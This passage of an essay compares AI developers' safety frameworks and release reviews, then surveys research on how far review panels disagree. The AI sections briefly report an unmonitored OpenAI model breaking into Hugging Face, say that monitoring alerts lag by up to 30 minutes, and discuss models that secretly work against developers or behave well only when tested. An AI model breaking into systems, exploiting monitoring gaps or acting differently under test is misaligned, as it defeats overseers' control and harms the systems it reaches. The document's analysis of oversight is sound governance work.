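Anthropic organises its reviews around risk reports, which it publishes every three to six months under the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect in February 2026. Each report explains what Anthropic's models can do, how they might cause a catastrophe, which safeguards are in place and how much risk remains overall. In some circumstances, outside experts review it too. The policy separates the measures Anthropic promises to take on its own from those it thinks the whole industry should adopt.

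At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive who looks after the Responsible Scaling Policy, make the main decisions. The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust oversee them. The trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic and can elect a majority of the board. The trust is more independent than any body in OpenAI's procedure except perhaps the board committee, but its power over a particular release is indirect. If it disagreed with a release, its strongest response would be to replace directors, which would probably take longer than the release.

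A regular report on all of a company's models lets reviewers see how the risks add up, and it suits a company that releases models every few months. But the company may release a new model between two reports, and somebody must then decide whether the old analysis still applies.

Google DeepMind tries to test its models often enough to get a warning before they reach one of its thresholds, which it calls Critical Capability Levels. After a warning, staff write a response plan. The February 2025 version of the company's Frontier Safety Framework named three bodies that might approve such a plan: the AGI (artificial general intelligence) Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. If a model has reached a level that calls for safeguards against misuse, Google can make it generally available only after the appropriate body has found the safety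 case adequate.

On paper, this gives Google's reviewers more power than OpenAI's, because their approval is a condition of release. But "the appropriate body" doesn't specify which council decides or what happens if two disagree. Google has said that Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's founders, led DeepMind's AGI Safety Council in 2025, and that Lila Ibrahim and Helen King chaired its other council. The company doesn't publish the councils' votes, and there seems to be no public list of all the members.

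Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021 to review OpenAI's most advanced models before release. Microsoft depends heavily on OpenAI's models, and the joint board let it take part in the review before it used them in its own products. The board's votes are not public. In February 2025 Microsoft published a framework for its own frontier models, which rates each tracked risk as low, medium, high or critical. Staff have to argue that safeguards have reduced the risk to low or medium and that the model's benefits outweigh the remaining risk. The executives in charge of AI governance, or their delegates, then decide whether to release the model.

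Microsoft's test explicitly covers whether the risk is worth taking, which is unusual. The other developers also weigh benefits, but a reader of OpenAI's framework could get the impression that release follows automatically once the safeguards are good enough.

### High, Critical and "sufficiently minimized"

OpenAI rates an ability "High" if it makes an existing danger significantly worse, and "Critical" if it could create a new kind of danger. The table shows one threshold for each rating.

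| | High: biological and chemical | Critical: cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | The model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats | With suitable tools and no human help, the model finds and develops "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" in many well-protected critical systems |
| Response | Security controls, and safeguards against misuse before external release | No further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards and security controls |
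| What a test can show | Whether people with basic training do better on a set task with the model than without it | Whether the model breaks into the systems in the test, and how much help it needs |
| What reviewers must judge | How much help is "meaningful", and whether the task resembles making a weapon | How many systems are "many", and whether those in the test are typical |

A zero-day exploit attacks a software flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. A model can also reach the Critical level by inventing and carrying out a new attack strategy when given only a general instruction.

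OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and "counterfactual" as compared with the tools available in 2021. The fixed year stops the threshold from rising whenever a competitor releases a better model. If OpenAI compared each model with last year's, a series of small improvements could make weapons much easier to build even if no single model gave "meaningful" help.

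The release condition is vaguer. A model rated High needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the associated risk before release, and one rated Critical needs them during development as well, but OpenAI doesn't give a number for what counts as sufficient. The Safety Advisory Group considers the model's ability, the ways it could cause harm, the effectiveness of the safeguards and the risk that other companies' models already pose. Members could agree on all four and still disagree about whether the safeguards are sufficient.

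The last factor can also lower the standard. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may reduce its own. It must first confirm the facts rigorously, judge that the change won't meaningfully increase overall risk, announce it publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. This is partly reasonable, because a safeguard achieves less when criminals can get the same help elsewhere. But OpenAI itself judges the overall risk, and if several companies had the same clause, one company's reduction could justify another's.

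### What tests can settle

Tests are most useful when the question is narrow, such as whether a model breaks into a particular server, and the company has chosen the passing score beforehand. OpenAI sets its warning scores in advance, so its staff can't easily decide afterwards that a worrying result was what they expected.

When a model gets a warning score, OpenAI also uses "holistic judgment" to decide whether the model has reached the threshold. This includes assessing how reliable the tests were. Such judgement is useful because a badly designed test can give a false alarm, but it also lets a panel explain away a good test whose result would delay a launch. A safer rule would let the panel raise a model's rating on judgement alone, but lower it only after new evidence, such as a deep dive, had shown that the first test was wrong.

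Low scores are harder to interpret than high ones. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements, treats test results as a lower bound on what a model can do. Somebody may later find a better prompt or give the model better tools. The framework also says that some tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold. A low score can do this only if the testers have come close to the model's full ability, and no test score can establish that. The panel has to judge how hard the testers tried and how much better a determined attacker might do.

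OpenAI has applied a safety margin by treating some models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence. This puts the burden of proof on the people who want fewer safeguards, much as the nuclear explosive reviewers did when they found weak protection against a credible hazard.

Safeguards raise a similar problem. Suppose a company makes 1,000 attempts to get weapon instructions past its filters, and all of them fail. By the rule of three, the upper limit on the success rate is 3 in 1,000. If attackers later make 100,000 similar attempts, up to about 300 could succeed. The real number could be far lower, but it could also be higher, because attackers don't choose their attempts at random, and once one of them finds a method that works, others copy it. OpenAI therefore also considers other evidence, such as how long it takes to fix a newly discovered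 trick and how often red teams can create accounts without detection.

It is even harder to show that a model won't cause harm on its own initiative. OpenAI lists five claims that could support this conclusion:

- the model isn't capable of causing the harm by itself;
- it applies human values even in unfamiliar situations;
- it reliably follows instructions that rule out the harm;
- people or other AI systems would notice and stop it;
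- it lacks the access it would need.

Testers can examine the first claim by giving the model difficult tasks and the last by attacking the closed environment. The claim about values rests mainly on judgement, because a model might behave well only when it detects a test.

Underestimating a model's ability can also lead to weak safeguards, because companies choose safeguards to match the ability they expect. OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face. According to Constantin, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI then made monitoring mandatory for reinforcement learning on its most capable models, which uses about 20% more computing. The monitors are supposed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. IT之家 reported that by November OpenAI also had a "control room" that can stop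 a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. If the target for alerts is still 30 minutes, an agent could do a lot of damage before anybody gives that order.

InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) describes OpenAI's proposal for industry-wide capability limits based partly on a more general measurement, perplexity. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next part of a text. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before a model passed each limit. For the first limit, the criteria would focus on whether people can still monitor the model.

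Perplexity takes few resources to measure and doesn't require guessing which dangerous tasks to test. But Pachocki concedes that the figures are hard to compare between companies and don't capture improvements that come from letting a model reason step by step. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published figures, because they come from its internal code. A perplexity limit could trigger a fuller review but not replace it, because perplexity reveals too little about any particular danger.

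### The assessors OpenAI admitted in November 2026

On 12 September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman pledged to give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, after Anthropic had made a similar promise. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would start work.

| Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
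| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether the safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | A second, broader study of monitoring is not yet agreed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 |
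| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, to monitor and debug training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

The assessors get material that outsiders rarely see. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists source code, training data, monitoring systems and partly trained versions of models, although each assessor gets only what it and OpenAI agree it needs. Apollo may state which questions it couldn't answer. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but can't ask for cuts just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions.

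The blogger thezvi, who covered the agreements in detail, welcomed the choice of organisations but concluded that their access was "nothing like employee level". The projects are short, and the assessors can't read the company's Slack messages or speak freely to whomever they like. Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can at least report the refusal.

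Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, made a similar complaint in an NPR story that Head Topics republished as *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. She thought only two of the four assessors could talk to employees at all. If an employee who isn't on Apollo's approved list contacts its team, the team must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. Employees who know about a problem may be the least willing to discuss it under those conditions.

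Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher who had recently left OpenAI, described watching outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access. Altman had already promised more, so Balesni had asked colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?" According to thezvi, Balesni and two other former safety researchers, all dismissed by OpenAI, saw the programme as a retreat from Altman's pledge.

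OpenAI responded in a statement to NPR that nobody has yet set standards for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can also ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Starting with a pilot is reasonable, especially when outsiders will handle trade secrets and unreleased models. But the absence of an industry standard doesn't explain why the pilot offers so much less than the "employee-level access" Altman described.

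The choice of subjects may matter more for release decisions than Slack. None of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. An assessor could find a flaw in an alignment test and still not know whether the Safety Advisory Group had been told about it, or whether the chief executive had followed the group's advice. The second Transluce project comes closest, because OpenAI intends to share information on how test results affect release decisions. METR had asked to analyse internal incidents such as the Hugging Face attack, but its agreed project is narrower. The assessors also cannot delay a release.

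### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act places duties on the developers of the most capable general-purpose models. Companies can show they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed, but Meta refused.

Under the code, a developer must define in advance how it will decide whether a risk is acceptable. It normally does this with measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that its models haven't reached. It must also allow a safety margin for errors in its tests and weaknesses in its safeguards. If the risk isn't acceptable, the developer must reduce it, or restrict, withhold or withdraw the model. If it goes ahead, it must write down why the risk is acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate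 that reasoning.

The last requirement is one of the best in the code. It resembles the list of reopening events in a good decision record, and it makes the developer consider, before the release, how it could be wrong. But the developer still chooses the tiers and the margin, so a company with lax tiers could follow the procedure perfectly and release a model that a stricter company would withhold.

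OpenAI has adapted its thresholds to the code. Its middle and top tiers for cyberattacks use nearly the same wording as High and Critical in the Preparedness Framework, but the legal document covers much smaller disasters, including a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. It is odd to use almost the same thresholds for 50 deaths as for thousands, because a weaker model might be able to help cause the smaller disaster. The directors of OpenAI Ireland Limited oversee these risks for the EU, but the document refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of who decides on releases. OpenAI (2026) calls the older framework "the foundation" of its approach.

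The document also commits OpenAI to consider every six months whether the report on its most capable models needs an update. OpenAI must update the report sooner if it has good reason to think that something, such as a serious incident or further training, has seriously weakened the case for accepting the risk.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The state can act when a company breaks its own rules, which gives companies a reason to write lenient ones. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleged that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro.

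The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is weaker in law because no court can enforce it. President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. Microsoft did not sign. The accord is voluntary and provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. OpenAI cited the accord when it announced the embedded assessors, so the accord may have had some effect, although Altman had made his pledge more than two weeks before the signing.

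### How the frameworks score, and the case for flexible wording

In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues tried to measure the quality of 12 companies' frameworks. They drew up 65 criteria based on risk management in other dangerous industries. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and responds to risks, and who is responsible.

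The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%, so the low scores partly reflect gaps shared by the whole industry. Almost none of the companies had stated in numbers how much risk they would tolerate, specified which model abilities would make them pause development, or looked systematically for unknown risks.

The researchers rated documents, so a company that scored 35% can behave better or worse than its score suggests. Their criteria also reward numerical risk limits, which some engineers distrust for systems without a known failure rate. A company that refused to invent a number would lose marks. The other two gaps are harder to excuse, because a developer doesn't need to estimate any probability to specify when it would stop or to search for dangers it hasn't thought of.

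Coggins and colleagues (2025) studied only OpenAI's framework and asked what it requires, encourages or merely allows. They concluded that it doesn't guarantee any particular safety practice, partly because the chief executive can approve a release whatever the reviewers think. Their reading is fair, although the board can overrule him.

Developers have a serious argument for flexible wording, because tests and attacks change quickly and a precise rule may soon measure the wrong thing. A rule that named one filter, for example, could force a company to keep it after attackers had learned to defeat it. OpenAI presents its list of safeguards as examples and acknowledges that many of the techniques need further research. Anthropic reported a related problem when it rewrote its policy in 2026: thresholds that had seemed clear on paper proved much more ambiguous when a real model came near them.

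OpenAI defines a model as reaching the Critical threshold for self-improvement if it makes a generation of progress possible in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. Reviewers could measure this easily, but only after the dangerous acceleration had been under way for months. OpenAI therefore added an earlier sign, "a superhuman research-scientist agent", which could give a warning in time but is much harder to judge.

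This is a good reason to keep the choice of tests and safeguards flexible, but it doesn't justify being vague about who must be convinced, what happens when the evidence is unclear, or whether anyone will learn that the reviewers objected. Rules on these points don't go out of date when a better model appears, and the nuclear weapon manuals set out most of them in a few pages.

Competition may explain more of the vagueness than science does. A company that binds itself to a strict rule could lose customers to one that doesn't. OpenAI makes this point in the proposals that InfoCom describes, and argues that shared standards would let careful companies keep developing without being at a disadvantage. The proposals leave open how anyone would enforce the standards and what role governments would play.

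## How far reviewers disagree about the same case

Two safety panels almost never judge the same case, so nobody knows how often a second panel would decide differently. Researchers have tested this with other kinds of reviewers by giving the same case to two or more groups working separately. The results are mostly discouraging, though some apply to safety panels better than others.

### How to measure agreement

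The simplest measure is the percentage of cases on which two reviewers agree, but it flatters them when one verdict is much more common than the other. Suppose two reviewers rate the same 100 cases:

| | Second reviewer accepts | Second reviewer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| First reviewer accepts | 80 | 7 |
| First reviewer rejects | 8 | 5 |

They agree on 85 cases. But the first reviewer accepts 87 cases and the second accepts 88, so they would often agree even if they picked their verdicts at random in those proportions. Both would accept 0.87 × 0.88 = 76.56% of the time and both would reject 0.13 × 0.12 = 1.56% of the time, which makes 78.12% agreement by chance. Cohen's kappa is a measure of inter-rater agreement, meaning how far reviewers give the same case the same rating beyond what chance would produce:

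kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

= (0.85 − 0.7812) / (1 − 0.7812) ≈ 0.31

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The two reviewers have a low kappa because they rarely agree on a rejection. Of the 20 cases that at least one reviewer rejected, both rejected only 5. A safety panel should worry most about those 20 cases.

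Kappa also depends on how common each verdict is. If the same reviewers had each accepted about half of the cases and still agreed on 85, their kappa would have been about 0.7. Anyone who reports a kappa should therefore include the table of verdicts used to calculate it.

For scores, researchers often use an intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between cases rather than between reviewers. Krippendorff's alpha works much like kappa but can handle scores and any number of reviewers. It falls below zero when reviewers agree less than they would by chance. None of these statistics measures whether the reviewers are right, because reviewers who make the same mistakes also agree.

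### Two hospital teams, one process

The experiment closest to a safety review took place in an English hospital trust and used failure mode and effects analysis, a method hospitals borrowed from the aerospace and car industries. A team maps a process, lists the ways each step could fail, and scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, for probability and for how hard it would be to detect. Multiplying the three scores gives a risk priority number between 1 and 1,000, which managers use to decide what to fix first.

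Shebl (2010), in *Promoting patient safety using Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (FMEA)*, recruited two teams of seven to analyse how staff prescribe, give and monitor two intravenous antibiotics. Each team had at least one senior doctor, one pharmacist and one nurse, and everyone worked under the same hospital policies. Both teams had the same facilitators and ground rules, and each held four 90-minute meetings.

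They described the process in similar steps, and each listed 50 possible failures. Only 17 failures appeared on both lists, and the teams didn't give the same risk priority number to any of them. These are some of the failures they shared:

| Failure | First team's number | Second team's number |
|---|---|---|
| The wrong patient gets the drug | 12 | 168 |
| Nobody tells the nurse about a new prescription | 14 | 210 |
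| The drug is out of stock | 16 | 210 |
| Staff continue the treatment when they should stop | 54 | 200 |
| The doctor prescribes the wrong dose | 80 | 160 |

The teams' lists of the five most serious failures had no items in common. If the hospital had acted on every failure with a number of 168 or more, it would have had 3 to fix according to the first team and 34 according to the second. No failure in the first team's analysis reached 200.

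Some of the differences probably came from who was on each team. The first team included a laboratory manager and treated laboratory analysis as a separate step. The second had four pharmacists and included two pharmacy reviews. It also tended to give higher scores, for no obvious reason.

The small overlap between the lists suggests that many failures were on neither. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking and releasing some, then counting how many of them turn up in a second catch. The same method gives a total of about 50 × 50 / 17 ≈ 147 failures, of which the two teams found only 83. This estimate is very rough, but more likely to be too low than too high, because both teams would have thought of the obvious failures, which increases the overlap.

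The hospital's own records support this suspicion. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, found 22 relevant incidents that staff had reported over three years. Seven were omitted doses, a failure that neither team had listed. Staff don't report every incident, so the records can't show how common each failure was.

Nuclear weapon reviewers must also list the routes to an accident before they can judge the barriers, so this experiment is directly relevant to their work. But it had only two teams, and none of the members had used the method before. An experienced panel with several weeks and a technical staff would presumably find more routes, but it can't know how many it misses if it has never compared its list with anyone else's.

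### Four panels, one pile of grant applications

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) uses panels of scientists to decide which medical research to fund. For *Your comments are meaner than your score* (2017), Pier, Raclaw and colleagues recruited 42 experienced reviewers and divided them into four mock panels, which reviewed applications from the same pool of 25. Three members of a panel read each application beforehand and scored it from 1 (best) to 9. The panel then discussed it for about 15 minutes. Afterward, the three readers announced their final scores and the other members wrote down their own. Those members were expected to stay within the range of the readers' scores unless they told the panel they were going outside it.

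Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, give the results as values of Krippendorff's alpha:

| Comparison | Alpha |
|---|---|
| Individual reviewers before the discussion | 0.08 |
| Members of the same panel after the discussion | 0.67 |
| Different panels after the discussion | −0.05 |

Discussion made the members of each panel agree with one another, but it didn't bring the panels' conclusions any closer together. Someone who sat on only one panel would have seen divided experts reach a shared view, and might reasonably have concluded that the view was well founded.

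In the meetings, which the researchers filmed, members often discussed what a score should mean, such as whether an application with a certain weakness could still get a 2. Members' scores converged more in panels that spent more time on this. Each panel seems to have worked out its own meaning for the scale, though four panels are too few to be sure.

A second paper by Pier, Brauer and colleagues, *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (2018), examined how individual reviewers turned the strengths and weaknesses they had written down into a rating. The reviewers did not agree on this either, and an application's outcome seemed to depend more on who read it than on the research it proposed. In *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* (Hamilton, 2018), one of the investigators said that each reviewer was "internally consistent".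 A reviewer who takes off two points for a weak method does so every time, but a colleague may take off only one.

These results may understate how much reviewers normally agree, because all 25 applications came from projects that eventually won funding and were probably more alike in quality than a normal batch. Any measure of agreement falls when the cases are very similar, even if the reviewers are competent. But a later experiment also found low agreement when 412 scientists reviewed 48 NIH applications, half of which had failed to win funding.

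Reviewers don't always disagree as much as they did in the NIH experiment. *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review* reports intraclass correlations of 0.18 to 0.37 at the US National Science Foundation and 0.38 to 0.55 at the Austrian Science Fund. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* reports high agreement among the experts who assess a European Union fellowship scheme, even before they confer. The procedures and statistics differ too much for a strict comparison.

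Safety panels have an easier task in one respect, because they usually judge whether a system meets a condition, whereas NIH reviewers judge how exceptional a proposal is. But a panel that grades its findings still has to turn a list of defects into a rating, which is where the NIH reviewers diverged. Members who announce their verdicts aloud, as NASA's managers do before a launch, are exposed to the same pull towards the views they have just heard.

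### Two committees, one conference

The largest experiments come from NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. In 2014 its organisers sent 166 submitted papers to two separate committees. According to *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), the committees agreed on only about half of the papers they accepted. Committees choosing at random would have agreed on 23.5%, the usual acceptance rate.

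The organisers repeated the experiment in 2021 with more than five times as many papers. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) reports that one committee accepted 206 papers and the other accepted 195, but only 99 were accepted by both. The committees made different decisions on 23% of all the papers in the experiment. That disagreement rate was 35% lower than chance would produce, compared with 31% lower in 2014. These percentages are almost equivalent to kappas of 0.35 and 0.31, so the committees agreed about as much as the invented reviewers above.

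Some of this disagreement was mild. The 2021 committees marked some papers as borderline, and if a borderline acceptance counts as consistent with a rejection, the rate of disagreement falls from 23% to 16%. The committees disagreed far more about which papers were outstanding. One chose 29 papers for the two highest categories and the other chose 25, but only 3 papers were chosen by both.

In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of grant reviewers agreed 81–82% of the time on whether a poor application deserved funding, but only 33–35% of the time on the top-scoring ones. Pairs with more expertise agreed no more often.

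A conference has limited places, so it has to reject some good papers, and two sensible committees may reject different ones. Safety panels have no quota, but engineers normally repair obvious defects before a review, so the cases that reach a panel may be mostly borderline ones, on which reviewers are least likely to agree.

### Several ethics committees, one medical trial

Research ethics committees resemble safety panels more closely than grant panels do. They are permanent, they combine experts with lay members, and researchers can't start a study without their approval. *Research ethics committee decision-making in relation to an efficient neonatal trial* describes how researchers, with help from England's Health Research Authority, submitted one application to 12 committees whose members didn't know that anyone else was reviewing it. The trial would have compared two common ways of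 giving blood transfusions to premature babies and enrolled babies unless their parents opted out.

Nine committees approved the trial and three rejected it because they thought opting out was not valid consent. All 12 had the same documents. The three that refused had a different view of what researchers owe to parents, and had not found a technical flaw that the others missed. A panel deciding whether a remaining risk is worth taking could split in the same way, and more testing would not settle the disagreement.

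The researchers chose an unusual consent procedure partly to see how committees would react, so a routine application would probably have divided them less. *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review* similarly argues that checklists and guidance can make committees apply known rules consistently, but that new research keeps raising questions the rules don't cover. Panels that review unfamiliar technology can expect many such questions.

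### When "unlikely" means 5% or 30%

Reviewers may also use the same word for different risks. The psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues studied this with sentences from the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The IPCC defines "unlikely" as a probability below 33% and "very unlikely" as one below 10%.

*Communicating about Uncertainty in Climate Change, Part II*, from Shaping Tomorrow's World, describes the first experiment, in which Budescu's team asked members of the American public what probability each sentence conveyed. One group had no guide to the words, a second could look up the IPCC's definitions at any time, and two more saw a numerical range beside the word in every sentence. People tended to read the words as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, and their readings varied with their politics and their views on climate change, but putting the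 range in the sentence helped.

The team found the same pattern in 24 countries and 17 languages. But even when people could see the figures, only 40% gave an answer that matched the IPCC's definition, according to Verma, Howgego and Padma. Budescu suspected that some people had let their own opinion of the event affect their answer. As experts, panel members would probably do better than the public at applying a definition in front of them, but they also have stronger opinions about the system under review.

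The experiment in *Using Specific Language to Describe Risk and Probability*, which used possible weather events, showed that people exaggerate the likelihood of a serious event when they describe it, and that their audience expects this and corrects for it. Giving each word for likelihood a fixed definition stops the exaggeration, but readers who still correct for it will underestimate the most serious risks.

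The IPCC's scale would also be too coarse for most safety panels. Its lowest category, "exceptionally unlikely", covers everything below 1%. One reviewer could correctly use it for a 1 in 200 chance of losing a crew, and another for the one-in-a-billion target in aviation.

### How a risk matrix can reverse two risks

A risk matrix is a table that combines a category of likelihood with a category of severity to give a rating. Here is a very simple one for financial losses:

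| | Minor: up to £1 million | Major: over £1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Likely: over 10% a year | Medium | High |
| Unlikely: up to 10% a year | Low | Medium |

Suppose a fire has an 11% chance of happening each year and would cost £1.1 million, while a flood has a 9% chance and would cost £9 million. The matrix rates the fire high because it is likely and major, but the flood only medium because it is unlikely and major. Yet the expected loss is 0.11 × £1.1 million = £121,000 a year for the fire and 0.09 × £9 million = £810,000 a year for the flood, nearly seven times as much.

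The risk analyst Tony Cox showed in 2008 that this problem is very hard to avoid. Eight to Late (2009), a management blog, explains his proof that when a matrix rates one risk medium and another high or low, it may have put them in the wrong order. Cox also calculated that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. A matrix can do worse than choosing at random when the most severe events are also the rarest, as they are for the hazards many safety panels deal with.

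*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats one of Cox's examples, which uses an older version of the US military's safety standard. A machine that leaks an ounce of fuel five times an hour gets a medium rating, and one that leaks 10 pounds once a week gets a high rating, even though the first machine spills more than 52 pounds a week. The ratings are wrong if the total amount of fuel matters, but someone worried about a single large spill catching fire might defend them.

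A matrix also distorts the disagreement between reviewers. Two reviewers who put the chance of the fire at 9% and 11% will give it different ratings, although they hardly disagree. Two who put it at 11% and 90% will give it the same rating, and the panel may not notice that they disagree.

Multiplying the scores, as the hospital teams did, doesn't help, because a severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4 but not necessarily twice as bad. Shebl and colleagues point out that the results can be erratic. A failure scored 3, 8 and 8 has a risk priority number of 192, and so does one scored 8, 3 and 8. If a reviewer raises the first score of each by one point, the first failure's number rises to 256 and the second's only to 216. Dean Franklin, Shebl and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis too little for too much?*, advise hospitals not to use the numbers to set priorities, but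 think the stage at which a team maps the process together is worth keeping.

*A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats* goes further and argues that an organisation short of time would do better with a very simple calculation or the informal judgement of experienced managers. That is a fair criticism of matrices that rank risks, but the US military's table for software has a more modest purpose. It is mainly used to set how much checking a program needs.

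### What might reduce the disagreement

The simplest remedy is to have members write down their ratings privately before they talk. This preserves what each of them thought before hearing the others, though it doesn't make them agree. Such ratings were needed to tell how much the NIH panels' discussions changed their members' minds. Pier and colleagues also cite a Finnish experiment in which 30 reviewers, divided into two panels, assessed the same 65 applications. Discussion did not make their scores more reliable.

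Panels that collect private ratings should still discuss the case. Ashley and Armitage (2010), in *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, compared ways of combining a team's scores and found that a mathematical procedure and a consensus can lead to different priorities. They cautiously preferred consensus, because members then have to explain their scores and may learn from the differences. A panel can do both by recording the private ratings beside the agreed one. It should collect the private ratings at the start of the meeting, because members may not complete them beforehand. When one of Shebl's teams chose to score its failures at home to save time, only two of the seven members did so.

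Averaging more reviewers also helps if their errors are independent. When the intraclass correlation for a single reviewer is *r*, the reliability of the average of *k* reviewers is

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

With *r* = 0.25, averaging the ratings of three reviewers gives a reliability of 0.5, and reaching 0.8 takes twelve reviewers. Few safety panels have twelve members who understand the same component. Averaging also doesn't correct a mistake that all the reviewers share, and it can hide something important that only one of them has noticed.

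Anchor cases are meant to help when reviewers interpret the same rating scale differently. An anchor is an old or invented case whose rating the panel has already agreed on, and members judge whether a new case is better or worse than it. Anchors should help reviewers who each apply their own standard consistently, as the NIH reviewers did, but there seems to be no direct test of them on safety panels. The nearest evidence is a Norwegian trial in which some grant reviewers received reports comparing their scores with the rest of the committee's. Agreement on scores remained about as low as before. If the panel was too lenient when it first rated an anchor, later ratings can repeat that mistake.

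Choosing different reviewers is unlikely to reduce disagreement much. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) analysed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders to see whether agreement depended on factors such as reviewers' experience, expertise or similarity to one another. Several of these factors were associated with agreement, but most of the effects were small.

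There is better evidence for using words with defined probability ranges. The IPCC experiments suggest that a panel should print the range next to the word each time, because a separate table helps readers less. Budescu (2016) also proposed letting authors narrow the range when they know more, for example by writing "likely (65%–75%)" where the standard range is 60% to 85%. Rare accidents need much lower categories. Britain's National Risk Register makes each category of likelihood five times as probable as the one below, and a panel could continue such a scale down to one in a million. Definitions make clear what a reviewer is claiming, but two reviewers may still choose different ranges when there is no failure rate. Structured elicitation of probabilities has methods for dealing with that.

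The most informative remedy is to send a sample of cases to a second panel. The Health Research Authority does this with English ethics committees in an exercise called Shared Ethical Debate, and compares the minutes of their meetings. For safety panels, the main obstacles are cost and secrecy. Repeating a whole review of a nuclear weapon would be very expensive, but a second group could grade a few of the findings using the same evidence, without seeing the first group's grades. Outside reviews of AI developers' risk reports could serve a similar purpose if the reviewers reached their conclusions before reading the company's.

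A small sample can't establish how often panels disagree. If two panels would differ on 23% of cases, as the NeurIPS committees did, the probability that they would agree on all of five cases that both judged is 0.77⁵ ≈ 0.27. With twenty cases, it is about 0.5%. A safety panel that hears only a few cases a year would need several years to collect that many. Even one disagreement would be useful, because the two panels could compare their reasoning and find out which assumption they didn't share.

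### Disagreement as information

*Registered report protocol* argues that some disagreement is desirable, because no reviewer knows the whole of a field and people with different expertise ought to notice different things. A panel would gain little from having both a metallurgist and a software engineer if they always gave a spacecraft the same rating.

There is less evidence that a split vote predicts anything about the case itself. *Do funding applications where peer reviewers disagree have higher citations?* examined 227 funded applications, with a median of 10 reviewers each. Applications that divided the reviewers did not lead to more highly cited research, but those with better average scores did. Because the study included only funded applications, it can't show what became of divisive ideas that the reviewers turned down. It also measured success by citations, whereas a safety panel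 wants to know whether an objection points to a real danger.

Disagreement is still worth reporting because the approving authority can act on the reason for it. If two of seven members think a barrier would fail in a fuel fire, the authority can pay for a fire test. If they accept the engineering but think the danger is too great for the benefit, a test would waste money, and the authority has to weigh the danger against the benefit itself. An average score would not show which objection the members had.

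## How a panel's judgement moves over time

A panel that refuses a spacecraft in March and accepts it in September may have learned something, or it may have grown used to the danger. Its answer can change because engineers altered the spacecraft, new evidence came in, the panel changed its criterion, or its members changed. Only a change in the spacecraft or the evidence can justify a different answer by itself. A new criterion may be better, but somebody has to give a reason for thinking so. A change of members does not make the spacecraft safer, even if the new members are wiser.

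A panel drifts when it gradually loosens its standards without new evidence to justify doing so. Its members find this hard to notice because several of these changes often happen together, and people who lower a standard usually believe they are following the evidence.

### The O-rings before Challenger

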